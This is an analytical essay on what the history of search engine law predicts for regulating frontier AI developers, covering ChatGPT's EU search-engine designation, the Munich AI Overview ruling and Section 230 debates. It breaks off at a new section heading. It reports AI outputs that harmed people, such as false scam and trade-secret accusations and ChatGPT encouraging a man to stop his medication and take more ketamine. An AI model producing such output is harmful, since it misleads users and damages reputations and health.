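# What the history of search engine regulation predicts about governing frontier model developers

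## How search engines and AI models work, and how search came to be regulated

Search engine regulation consists of the statutes, court rulings and agency decisions that determine what companies such as Google are liable for, must remove and must disclose. It began in 1996, when the US Congress shielded online services from liability for what other people publish. Since then, courts and regulators, most of them in the United States and the European Union, have ruled on false claims in search results, individuals' requests to remove old links tied to their names, Google's treatment of its rivals and the secrecy of ranking formulas.

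Frontier model developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same questions. People ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini what they used to type into a search box, and in August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, reportedly a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Whether thirty years of search law predict how governments will treat these developers depends partly on how the two technologies work, because many of the rules rest on assumptions about how a search engine works.

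### From a web page to a ranked list

Nobody keeps a central register of web pages. Google explains in its guide for website owners that it finds pages with crawlers, programs that follow links from known pages to new ones, and that it also accepts lists of addresses from site owners. Its main crawler, Googlebot, downloads each page and runs the page's code in a recent version of Chrome to get what a visitor would see. A site owner can keep the crawler out with a small file called robots.txt.

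Google then indexes the page. Its software analyses the text, images and labels, groups near-identical pages together and picks one to represent the group. It also records signals such as the page's language, the country it concerns and how usable it is. The resulting search index is a stored, searchable copy of web pages from which the engine selects its results. Google leaves many pages out, but it has disclosed an index of more than 400 billion documents, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Robust Google Search Antitrust Remedies for an Uncertain AI Future*.

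When a query arrives, the engine searches its index rather than the live web and ranks the matching pages by hundreds of factors, including the user's location, language and device. A search for "bicycle repair shops" returns different results in Paris and Hong Kong. Google does not accept payment for a higher rank, and it sells advertisements separately. The engine displays the results as a page of links, each with a title and a short preview called a snippet. Other people write and host the linked pages, and Google can remove one link from the results without taking the page offline or changing the rest of the index.

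### From training text to a generated answer

A language model starts from much the same raw material as a search engine, but uses it to learn to predict words. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model fills such gaps almost at random. After each attempt, the training process slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determines its output, so that more likely words score higher. OpenAI repeats this over datasets of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, according to its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. A later stage, post-training, improves performance, reliability and safety.

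A trained model answers a question by predicting one token at a time. Several continuations are usually plausible and the choice among them is partly random, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

OpenAI maintains that a finished model keeps no copies of its training data, and the company's *Approach to data and AI* uses the slogan "learning machines, not databases". OpenAI has a legal interest in that description, because claims about copying and erasure are easier to make if a copy exists. It also removes duplicates from its training data to lower the risk that a model will repeat that data, which would be unnecessary if models could never reproduce their training text. Still, unlike a search index, the weights hold no entry for a given person or company that an engineer could look up and delete.

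Grounding combines the two technologies by having the system retrieve web pages first and the model base its answer on them. According to Google's guide to its generative search features, the ordinary ranking systems retrieve relevant pages from the index, and the model generates a response with links to them. The model may also issue several related searches at once, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals" for a question about a weedy lawn. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the list of results, works this way. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) reports that it has an audience of more than a billion people.

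ChatGPT similarly turns a user's question into search queries. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8, and ChatGPT sends the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" to an outside search company. It may send more specific queries after the first results come back.

### Who has an index

Grounding needs an index, and developers differ in their access to one. Google runs the world's most heavily regulated search engine and also trains Gemini, a leading family of models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, did not start as search companies. When OpenAI added web search to its chatbot, it relied on third-party providers and content from partner publishers, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT search*. It now also runs a search crawler. But in 2025 Nick Turley, its head of product for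 ChatGPT, testified in the US antitrust case against Google that OpenAI's index had not matched Google's in size or comprehensiveness, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

If a regulator puts a new duty on Gemini, it may simply be continuing to regulate Google under existing orders. That would be weak evidence about what Anthropic should expect. A duty on OpenAI or Anthropic, which have no record as search monopolists, would be stronger evidence about how regulators will treat AI models in general.

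### One query, three kinds of answer

In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing business together with the German word for "scam", according to the judgment of the Munich Regional Court I (2026). Google's autocomplete suggested the word to anyone who typed the name.

With a plain list of links, the user would have had to read the linked pages. Google told the court that review sites carried complaints about unfriendly service and paid subscriptions that customers had not received, with the publisher's stock reply underneath. Forum users complained of unjustified payment reminders. Some of these complaints may be fair and others unfair, but each has an author whom the publisher can answer or sue.

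The user got an AI Overview that opened with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It then described the typical scams and what victims should do. It also tied the publisher to other companies, a connection that the publisher denied and none of the linked pages made. The source cited first, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher. A search six days later produced a different text with the same source, and one in February, after the publisher had complained, produced a text much like the earlier ones. Later versions told users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. The court treated the text as Google's own statement, and Google has said it will appeal the ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

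Google wrote in 2025 that AI Overviews generally do not "hallucinate" in the way other language-model products might, because high-quality web results must support what they show. Its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, says more bluntly that they "can and will make mistakes." One lawsuit cannot establish how often they do, but it shows that grounding does not prevent a model from combining real pages wrongly.

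A chatbot that is not using the web answers the same question from its weights alone, without retrieving pages or providing links. The quality of its answer depends on how much the training data contained about the company. OpenAI notes that its models sometimes produce personal information about people who appear many times on the public internet, such as public figures. A small publisher will probably have left little trace, so the user may get general advice on checking a business, a statement that no information is available, or a fluent guess. Another user may get a different answer, and the publisher has no results page where it can see what users are told. ChatGPT may start a web search by itself when a question would benefit from current information, so users mostly get answers of this kind when search is switched off or does not start.

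### Search regulation, 1996 to 2026

The law of search grew in four strands.

Safe harbours free a service from liability for other people's content, sometimes on conditions. The best known is Section 230, a US law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, it protects providers from liability for information supplied by someone else, but not for information they develop themselves. For copyright, the Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* lists "information location tools", which include search engines, among the functions that US law protects.

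- 8 February 1996: Section 230 becomes law in the United States.
- 28 October 1998: the Digital Millennium Copyright Act creates the US copyright safe harbours.
- 8 June 2000: the EU adopts its E-Commerce Directive, with safe harbours for transmission, caching and hosting.
- 14 May 2013: Germany's Federal Court of Justice makes Google responsible for unlawful autocomplete suggestions once it knows of them.
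- 27 February 2018: the same court requires a search engine to act only on notice of an obvious violation.
- 19 October 2022: the EU adopts the Digital Services Act (DSA), which keeps the safe harbours and adds duties for large services.
- 28 May 2026: the Munich court holds Google directly liable for an AI Overview.

Delisting removes a link from the results for a person's name while the page itself stays online.

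- 13 May 2014: the EU Court of Justice rules, in a Spanish case against Google, that people may demand it.
- 25 May 2018: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with a written right to erasure, starts to apply.
- 24 September 2019: the Court of Justice rules that EU law does not require delisting worldwide.
- 8 December 2022: the Court of Justice requires delisting where the person proves that the information is manifestly inaccurate.

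Antitrust law restrains dominant firms after an offence. Ex ante rules, which apply before anyone has shown one, joined it later.

- 30 November 2010: the European Commission opens an investigation of Google Search.
- 3 January 2013: the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) closes its inquiry into search bias without a case.
- 27 June 2017: the Commission fines Google €2.42 billion for self-preferencing, the ranking of its own shopping service above rivals.
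- 18 July 2018: the Commission fines Google €4.34 billion over its terms for Android phones.
- 20 October 2020: the US Justice Department sues Google over the deals that made it the default search engine on devices.
- 14 September 2022: the EU adopts the Digital Markets Act (DMA), with fixed conduct rules for the largest digital companies.
- 6 September 2023: the Commission names Google's parent a gatekeeper, a company subject to those rules, for Search among other services.
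- 5 August 2024: a US federal judge finds that Google illegally maintained a search monopoly.
- 2 September 2025: the same judge orders Google to share some search data and declines to order the sale of Chrome.
- 4 June 2026: the UK competition authority imposes a conduct requirement on Google for publishers, in force from 3 December, as PPC Land's *AI Mode* records.
- July 2026: the Commission orders Google to share search data with rivals, some chatbots included, as Search Engine Journal reported.

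Ranking transparency covers duties to disclose what determines the order of results.

- June 2002: FTC staff tell search engines to label paid placements clearly.
- June 2013: FTC staff repeat and update that advice.
- 12 July 2020: an EU regulation requiring search engines to publish their main ranking parameters starts to apply.
- 25 April 2023: the Commission designates Google Search and Bing as very large online search engines (VLOSEs) under the DSA, with yearly risk assessments and outside audits.
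- 31 August 2026: ChatGPT joins them.

### How to carry a pattern over

A common way to apply lessons from an older technology to a newer one is to compare their features. In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, Appel (2024) compared generative AI with social media. Both technologies moderate content, adapt to users' preferences and are opaque, but a chatbot converses with the user directly and usually gives a single output. Appel judged most of the differences to be ones of degree, and carried over recommendations such as audits and access for researchers. However, one missing feature can matter more than many shared ones if it is the reason the rule exists. Appel identified liability and copyright as areas where the two technologies might differ.

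A better test asks about causes, and it has three steps:

1. Name the pattern in the history of search.
2. Name what caused it.
3. Ask whether that cause holds for models.

In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a search engine has to act only after it is notified of an obvious violation. The court reasoned that an engine has no dealings with the people who write the pages it lists and cannot reasonably check those pages in advance, and that the web would be unusable without search engines. This reasoning applies equally well to a list of links inside a chatbot. It is weaker for an answer grounded in web pages, because the developer can compare the answer with those pages, as the Munich judges pointed out. When a model answers without grounding, there are no pages to compare, but there is also no outside author to pursue. The ruling therefore supports a different prediction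 for each of these three products.

It is hard to identify why search came to be regulated, because although judges write down their reasons, legislatures act from several motives at once. The EU may have passed the DMA because of something about search, such as the advantage that more users and more data give the leader, or because legislators were impatient with antitrust cases that ran for a decade. If impatience was the cause, it could also lead to regulation of AI developers, whatever their technology is like.

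The record is also thin. It covers one industry and mostly one firm, since nearly every entry in the antitrust list concerns Google. Without a comparable period in which several search engines were equally large, it is hard to tell which rules came from the nature of search and which from Google's size, wealth and conduct. The entries are not independent either, because the European rulings on delisting all build on the 2014 judgment. A list of laws and cases also mostly omits the times a government examined search and did nothing, which a forecaster needs just as much.

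Evidence from other industries can fill some of the gap. The Knight-Georgetown Institute pointed to a 1956 settlement that required AT&T to license its patents, and cited an estimate that innovation rose 12% relative to comparable patents outside the settlement. The institute acknowledged that this decree went much further than anything the US government proposed for Google. Transistor patents also differ from a search index, so drawing on other industries enlarges the sample but makes the comparisons looser.

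Most of the law on search engines comes from the United States and the EU, which took different approaches. The United States has no counterpart to European delisting, and the EU has nothing as broad as Section 230, so a Court of Justice ruling is a better guide to future regulation in the EU than in the United States. Search engines also developed without a statute on search technology itself, whereas models in the EU fall under the AI Act as well as the DSA. AI Forensics' *From 'Googling' to 'Asking ChatGPT'* (2025) places AI search uneasily between the two laws, since the DSA focuses on continuing oversight of user-generated content and the AI Act on product safety before release. The history of search offers little guidance on what regulators do when two such regimes cover the same product.

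## The view that search rules should extend to chatbots

The simplest prediction from the history of search is that governments will extend search law to any chatbot that looks things up on the web. Someone who used to type a question about a medicine or an election into Google now asks ChatGPT, which can fetch web pages and report what they contain. EU lawmakers put heavy duties on large search engines because those engines influence what millions of people read. A product that returns a paragraph instead of ten links has at least as much influence, and may well have more, because fewer users go on to check the pages. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites research in which Google users who saw an AI summary were only about half as likely to click through to a website, and an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of its queries.

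Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi add an economic argument in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). Chatbots use publishers' work but send few readers back. The three writers quote a figure that click-through rates from chatbots are 95.7% lower than those from traditional search. The figure came through a publishers' trade group, which has a stake in it, but its direction fits the Google research. They argue that because the DSA requires the largest services to assess risks to media pluralism, designation would make a developer account for the readers publishers lose to its product.

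### Article 3(j), element by element

Article 3(j) of the DSA, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, defines a search engine as an "intermediary service" that lets users enter queries on any subject, as keywords, voice requests, phrases or other input. The service searches "in principle, all websites", or all those in one language, and returns results "in any format" in which the user can find the information.

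Queries are the easy part, since people type or speak to ChatGPT about anything they like.

The condition about websites is harder. Site owners can block OpenAI's crawler, so ChatGPT cannot search every page. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that such gaps do not matter, because the words "in principle" allow for paywalls and opt-outs, and Google itself leaves most of the web's trillions of pages out of its index. That seems right, since no search engine would qualify if the law required a complete index.

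The advocates' strongest argument rests on the phrase "in any format" in the DSA's definition of a search engine. The legal scholar Botero Arcila relied on it when she argued in 2023 that some language models could already meet the definition, as Bassini and Palumbo recount in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026). The EU adopted the DSA a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so legislators cannot have had it in mind. They did consider chatbots when they wrote the AI Act. Its Recital 119 describes a chatbot that searches in principle all websites, works the results into its existing knowledge and generates a single output, and treats this as one way to provide a search engine. Recitals are not binding by themselves, and this one belongs to a different statute, but it is the nearest thing to a statement by the legislators on whether a chatbot can be a search engine.

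The remaining term is "intermediary service". The DSA recognises three kinds: services that merely transmit information, services that cache it temporarily, and hosting services, which store information that users provide, at the users' request. Even Google Search fits none of them neatly. Lorente and Gardhouse classify search engines as hosts because these engines store users' queries to personalise results, and they extend the reasoning to ChatGPT's stored conversations. This is strained, because hardly anyone types a query in order to have it stored. Vermeulen and Lemoine, two specialists in digital regulation who have argued for designation since 2023, have a simpler answer. They observed in an early post that search engines had never fitted the three categories, and that the DSA covers them anyway because it defines them by name. On that reading, ChatGPT cannot be excluded for fitting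 the categories poorly, since Google Search also fits them poorly and is covered.

The case for applying search rules is much weaker when ChatGPT answers from its weights alone. Lorente and Gardhouse contend that the model is still doing something similar to looking up an index, and cite experiments in which a simple mathematical operation on a model's internal state approximated its recall of a fact. Those experiments support the claim that weights store facts, but they do not show that the model searches websites. If storing facts were enough, an encyclopaedia on a hard disk would also be a search engine. In their early post, Vermeulen and Lemoine drew a narrower line, under which models working from fixed data arguably fall outside the definition and models that bring in current web pages may fall inside it.

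### The designation of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the Commission adopted the advocates' conclusion and designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These duties centre on assessing and reducing the risks the service creates for society, and breaches can cost up to 6% of global annual revenue.

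The EU threshold is 45 million monthly users, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT. That is more than Bing's 119 million and well below Google Search's 364 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). All three numbers come from the companies. OpenAI's is an average for the six months to March 2026, as Search Engine Journal reported. It counts only search users, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's published EU figures exclude every other use of ChatGPT, according to the trade outlet PYMNTS. The figure for the previous six months was 120.4 million, so the search audience grew by about a third.

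In one short paragraph of public reasoning, the Commission described ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concluded that this makes it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Before the decision, a Commission source said in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can send users to a website if they ask. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, as Grok is inside X. Whether a model is treated as a search engine could therefore depend on the product it is part of.

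The Commission's other option was to call ChatGPT a platform, the DSA category for social networks and marketplaces. Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers are other people's content, because platforms have a safe harbour for what their users upload.

ChatGPT's designation under the DSA applies search law to a company that never had a search monopoly, which makes it better evidence than another duty on Google. But it is limited evidence because the Commission did not have to impose the category on a company that rejected it. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), OpenAI had been filing reports under the DSA's general rules for search engines since 2024.

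### Google's attempt to keep chatbots out

In a parallel case under the DMA, which obliges Google to share search data with rival search engines, Google's parent company Alphabet argued that chatbots are not search engines and so have no claim to the data. The Commission rejected the argument on 16 July 2026, six weeks before it designated ChatGPT. Google must start sharing the data in January 2027, and chatbots that offer search are eligible to receive it, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

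Alphabet called chatbots "virtual assistants" and argued that people use them for a different purpose than search engines. It also argued that they cannot handle navigational queries, in which someone types a site's name to reach it. According to PPC Land, which reviewed the Commission's reasoning of more than 300 pages, the Commission replied that "any subject" in the legal definition refers to a query's topic, not the user's purpose. It also found that chatbots can handle navigational queries, because they include links in their answers, supply them on request, or can be instructed to return a site's main link whenever the user enters only a name. The last example is unconvincing, because a chatbot that needs such an instruction does not act like a search engine by default. But Alphabet's point would fail even without the Commission's reply, because the definition does not require a service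 to be good at navigational queries.

The Commission's stronger reason concerns grounding, in which a search component supplies a chatbot's language model with web pages. This component crawls, indexes, processes queries, retrieves and ranks, and the Commission found that it does not differ from the search component of a traditional search engine. One unnamed company told the Commission that it was building its own search engine to serve about 80% of its traffic from its own index. Grounding therefore counts as a search engine function, and a service counts as a search engine even when it is part of a broader product.

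This finding has a firmer legal basis than the ChatGPT designation. The DMA takes its definition of a search engine from the 2019 EU regulation on ranking parameters. That definition is nearly identical to Article 3(j) of the DSA, but it uses the term "digital service" instead of "intermediary service", so the most awkward element of the DSA test does not apply.

Although the Commission read search law broadly, it did not extend that reading to the models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, recipients may use Google's data to improve their search, including the retrieval that grounds a chatbot's answers, but may not train general-purpose AI models on it.

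### Is a chatbot an intermediary, and what about ordinary chat?

Bassini and Palumbo raise the objection that advocates find hardest to answer, which is that a chatbot's provider looks more like a publisher than an intermediary. EU law gives intermediaries special treatment because they do not control the content they carry, but a chatbot's user supplies only the prompt and the system produces the rest. Hacker and colleagues, whom Lorente and Gardhouse discuss, made a similar point in 2023. They argued that a host can lose its legal status merely by promoting its users' content, and that writing the content goes much further than promoting it.

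Bassini and Palumbo would still apply the DSA to chatbots. They propose that developers accept duties to manage risk in exchange for an intermediary's lighter liability for unlawful output. This proposal is sensible, but it implies that the existing categories do not fit chatbots. Ershad (2026) concludes more directly that the EU needs a new category, which he calls "Enhanced Generative Intermediaries".

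The other objection concerns scope. Joan Barata, a law professor, told Jahangir (2025), in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. Stan relays an example from Politico in which asking ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election should now fall under the DSA, while talking with it about whom to vote for may not, although misinformation is at least as likely there. The Commission designated "ChatGPT" without qualification. Bassini wrote afterwards, in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, that it remains open whether the Commission will apply the rules to the whole service or only to the search features.

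The DSA requires a designated company to assess risks from its service and from "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat could qualify as a related system, which would bring it under the same duty. Precedent only partly supports them, because the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging.

This matters because some of the worst harms involve no search at all. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a New York Times investigation that found ChatGPT had reinforced a man's delusions and encouraged him to stop his medication and take more ketamine. The AI Act covers such cases only in part. Bassini and Palumbo explain that its risk duties for the most capable models apply to the model before anyone builds a product around it. A developer can test how a model responds to talk of suicide and train it to respond better, but warning the user, interrupting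 the session or contacting emergency services are functions of the app. AI Forensics identified the same gap between the two laws in its 2025 study of Copilot in Bing, Gemini and ChatGPT. Bassini notes that the designation now gives the Commission the power to require such safeguards inside ChatGPT.

The test of causes from the previous section gives a split result here. The EU put its heaviest duties on large search engines because of their reach and their influence on public life. Those reasons also apply to ChatGPT, whether or not a given conversation uses the web, but the definition in Article 3(j) is narrower. If the Commission keeps to the definition, search law will cover less than half of what people do with ChatGPT, by the 46% estimate. If it goes by reach and influence instead, it will be using search law to supervise conversations, and the history of search offers no model for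 that.

Cost is a lesser objection. Schaal et al. cite estimates that compliance costs a single large platform $150 million to €260 million, and warn that this may deter newcomers. However, the threshold of 45 million users exempts newcomers until they are very large.

### What to expect if the view is right

If another stand-alone assistant with web search declares more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, the Commission will probably designate it as a search engine within about a year. It designated ChatGPT ten months after OpenAI first declared user numbers above the threshold. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said it "will not hesitate to designate" services that qualify. The prediction would be wrong if the Commission left such a service undesignated for much longer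 or put it in a different category. Gemini would be a weak test because Google already has the duties of a designated search engine for Search.

If the Commission opens formal proceedings against OpenAI under the DSA by the end of 2028, they will probably cover conversations in which ChatGPT did not search the web, most likely over minors or mental health. Whether it will open any is less certain. The Commission opened proceedings against the shopping platform Temu five months after designating it and fined it about two years after designation, but all the fines PPC Land reports were imposed on platforms, not on Google Search or Bing.

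EU courts will probably agree that a chatbot with web search is a search engine under the DMA. ChatGPT's DSA designation is more vulnerable to legal challenge. Amazon and Zalando both challenged their designations in court, and if OpenAI does the same, its best argument will be that a service that writes its own answers is not an intermediary. If the court accepted that argument, ChatGPT would be exempt from the DSA's search duties but would keep its claim to Google's data under the DMA.

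## The view that search rules fail because models write their own answers

OpenAI's best argument against being designated a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act is that ChatGPT writes its own answers and so is not an intermediary. That argument would hurt OpenAI in a defamation case, because it would also rule out the safe harbours for intermediaries. Many lawyers and legislators, most of them with no stake in that law, think search engines got lenient rules because they point to pages that others wrote, and that a model that writes its own answers should not get the same treatment.

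Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, the main US safe harbour, agree. They wrote in *The authors of Section 230* (2023) that the law does not protect anyone who creates content even in part, and that applications such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content." Wyden, a Democratic senator, repeated the point in February 2026, according to Medill on the Hill's *As Section 230 Turns 30, AI Emerges as New Fault Line* (2026). Judges need not defer to what legislators say about a statute decades later, but Cox, a former Republican congressman, is a director of NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, so he was not arguing for the industry's interest. *Sorry Sydney*, from the advocacy group Public Knowledge, goes further and argues that a shield would leave society with the costs of a barely tested technology while companies kept the benefits.

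### Three facts behind search law

One of the three facts on which search law rests is that someone other than the search engine wrote the content. If the law spares the engine, an injured person can still answer or sue the page's author. In Senate testimony, Brad Carson, who heads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the world that Section 230 assumes as one of "active users and passive platforms" (*Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, 2026). He argued that a model's developer is not passive, because it selects the training data, tunes the model and sets the terms on which it runs.

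A search engine also cannot check billions of pages before listing them, and a duty to do so would have reduced web search to a directory of approved sites.

Finally, a search engine can remove a link without changing the source page. This makes removal easy, and it limits the damage when an engine removes a link it should have kept, because the page stays online and readers can reach it in other ways.

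How far these facts hold depends on which of three products the user has in front of them. One app may offer all three.

| Fact behind search law | List of links | Grounded answer | Answer from training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else wrote the content | True | True of the pages, but not of the wording or of any claim the pages lack | False, apart from the user's prompt and any text the model repeats |
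| Nobody could check it all in advance | True | Partly true: software can compare an answer with the few pages behind it | True, but only because the product can generate endless new text |
| A link can go while the source stays | True | True of a cited page, but not of a claim the model composed | False: there is no link |

All three facts still hold when ChatGPT displays a list of links, but almost none hold when a model answers from training alone. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) report in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that a version of ChatGPT falsely said Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They suggest that the model linked him to the offence because he had written academic articles about trade secrets. Because the model wrote the claim itself, Lemley had no page to complain about and no author to sue.

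A developer cannot read its model's answers in advance, just as a search engine cannot check every page. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) points out that Google's parent company cannot predict every response Gemini will give. But a food company cannot taste every jar it sells, and it is still held responsible for a bad one. Search engines were excused for not checking pages because other people had written them, so the argument for treating model developers differently depends mostly on authorship.

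### What follows in each area

Under the search approach to liability, an injured person seeks redress from the author, and the search engine is expected to act once it knows of a problem. If a model composed the false claim, there is no author to pursue. The law professor Eugene Volokh warned in 2023 that immunity would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone," as Reason recounts. Notifying the developer also works less well, because the model may give the next user a different falsehood. The developer would therefore be answerable for the output as a publisher is, though a plaintiff would still have to prove the case. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author expect that companies may be unable to run AI lawyers or doctors profitably under that liability, and write "We're OK with this outcome" in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*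 (Schneier on Security, 2026).

A person can ask Google to delist a page, but that does not help when no page contains the disputed statement. In the Munich case, none of the linked pages made the connection that the publisher denied, so only Google could correct it, as ASIS (2026), an association of security professionals, noted. An answer from training alone is harder still to correct, since the developer must block the statement in the output or change the model itself, a process called unlearning. Delisting also leaves the original page available, whereas changing a model may remove the product's only version of the information.

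Competition law for search has dealt largely with position on a page, as in the European Commission's shopping case against Google, but a single written answer has no ranked positions. A rule that gives a publisher's link a fair rank does little for the publisher if readers stop at the answer. Chatbots do send some readers to publishers, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite a count of 25 million referrals from ChatGPT to news sites between January and May 2025, up from 1 million the year before. But a developer could still favour its own services in what the answer recommends, and a regulator would have to detect that bias across answers that differ from user to user.

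People who use a list of links read the pages themselves, so ranking transparency gives them most of what they need. When a model writes an answer from retrieved pages, ranking transparency explains why it received those pages, but not why it merged two companies into one. When a model answers from training alone, there is no ranking to explain. Even Lorente and Gardhouse accept that training compresses text so thoroughly that nobody can attribute the resulting knowledge to specific sources. Regulators would have to ask for something else, such as a description of the training data or error rates on standard tests.

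### Search engines already wrote some of their own text

Defenders of immunity reply that search engines have long done more than link to pages. Google's software chooses which words of a page to put in a snippet. Its autocomplete suggests phrases drawn from what other people typed, which may not appear on any page. An answer box shows a passage from a page above the results as the answer. US courts have nonetheless treated snippets and autocomplete suggestions as other people's content, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

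The lawyer Jess Miers made the fullest case for protecting generative AI under Section 230 in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She argued that ChatGPT draws on text that third parties put online, produces nothing until a user types a prompt, and predicts words much as autocomplete does. Replying to a reader, she emphasized the prompt more than the reuse of web text. Techdirt's *Even If You Hate Both AI And Section 230* (2023) added that there is "simply no limiting principle" to separate AI output from automatic summaries of search results.

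There is a workable distinction between claims that somebody had already published and claims that first appear in the output, even though AI and search can't be cleanly separated and search engines now use language models. *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, proposes roughly this distinction. It would protect a company whose model aggregates existing information, even defamatory information, but not one whose model fabricates it. Volokh makes a similar distinction in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, where he objects to programs that make accusations "out of text that entirely lacks such accusations." The distinction doesn't depend on the type of product, so a chatbot that quotes a newspaper accurately would be protected, and a search snippet that drops the word "not" may be unprotected. Unclear boundaries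 also don't always lead to immunity, as Germany's 2013 ruling against Google over autocomplete showed.

The argument from the prompt is strongest when the user asks for the falsehood. Someone who requests an invented story about a neighbour's crimes has supplied the accusation, and Miers still finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. The argument is weak when the user asks an honest question, as when someone who only suspected the Munich publisher searched for its name and "scam", and the AI Overview answered "Yes."

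Miers no longer defends the broad claim. According to Reason, she now says that chatbot output expresses the developers' own editorial framing and doesn't just remix other people's text, which makes developers "at least partial 'creators'" of it. She expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity.

### Why grounded answers are the hard middle case

Henderson and colleagues place models on a spectrum from a search engine that retrieves text to a creative engine that invents it. A system that may only display exact quotations sits near the retrieval end. It closely resembles a snippet and would probably keep its immunity, but it can still do harm. One such system answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting the part of a medical website headed "Do Not Do This."

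Grounded answers are an intermediate case because a single paragraph can mix claims repeated from sources, distorted claims, and claims no source made. Suppose a Google AI Overview repeats a newspaper's report that a restaurant failed a hygiene inspection, but says the restaurant closed for two months when the newspaper said two weeks. It also mentions a fine that a different restaurant of the same name paid, and advises people to eat elsewhere, which no source did. EFF's approach would protect the report of the inspection and expose Google to liability for the fine. The wrong closing period and the advice fall into what EFF calls a grey area. A court would have to assess each sentence separately, although users see one confidently worded paragraph with links.

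Henderson and colleagues warn that the links can make matters worse by giving an invented claim the authority of a source that never made it. A model can also copy a real source accurately but drop its context. In 2024 an AI Overview recommended eating at least one small rock a day, drawing on an article from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, that an engineering software company had reposted. Gray and Block, in *Beyond the Search Bar*, point out that neither the newspaper nor the company had done anything wrong, so immunity for Google would have left a sick user with nobody to sue. They compare an AI Overview to an academic's review article, in which the synthesis is the reviewer's own work even though the studies are other people's. The comparison fits a summary that combines several sources better than one that paraphrases a single page.

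A rule based only on authorship also has a drawback. A developer that pays people to write example answers for training gets a safer system, but it looks more like an author. One that relies on its users' ratings looks more like a platform, but its users can manipulate the model. Henderson and colleagues therefore oppose both broad immunity and broad liability, and want courts to consider which designs their rulings reward. The most serious weakness in the view that models fall outside search law because they write is that authorship determines who is responsible but does not by itself reward the developer who takes more care.

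### Predictions

The first US federal appeals court to decide whether Section 230 covers a false claim that a model wrote and that appears in no source will probably rule that it does not. Trial courts already lean that way. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes two rulings from March 2026. One denied Meta immunity because its AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of an advertisement, while the other granted immunity where the complaint concerned only which advertisements Meta promoted. In July a court refused to dismiss a suit against Google over false AI statements about the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The prediction would be wrong if an appeals court granted immunity by analogy with search snippets.

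If Google pursues its appeal in Germany, the higher court will more likely than not keep Google directly liable for claims that do not appear in any of the linked pages. The court could instead extend the German rule for autocomplete, which would make Google liable only after notice.

Answer engines may also stop naming businesses that they could confuse with others, as Manic (2026) expects in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*. Researchers could test this by searching for several hundred small firms by name with the word "scam," in Germany and in a country without such a ruling. If AI Overviews shown to German users still name the firms just as often at the end of 2027, with the ruling still in force, liability will have changed less than its supporters hope.

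## Two opposite lessons about timing: regulate late, or regulate early

The history of search supports two opposite answers about when governments should regulate model developers. Search engines developed under light rules in the United States, so one camp concludes that governments should leave a young industry alone. The other camp wants rules for model developers while there is still competition to protect, because the US government sued Google over its search deals only in 2020, when few rivals remained.

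### The light-touch argument

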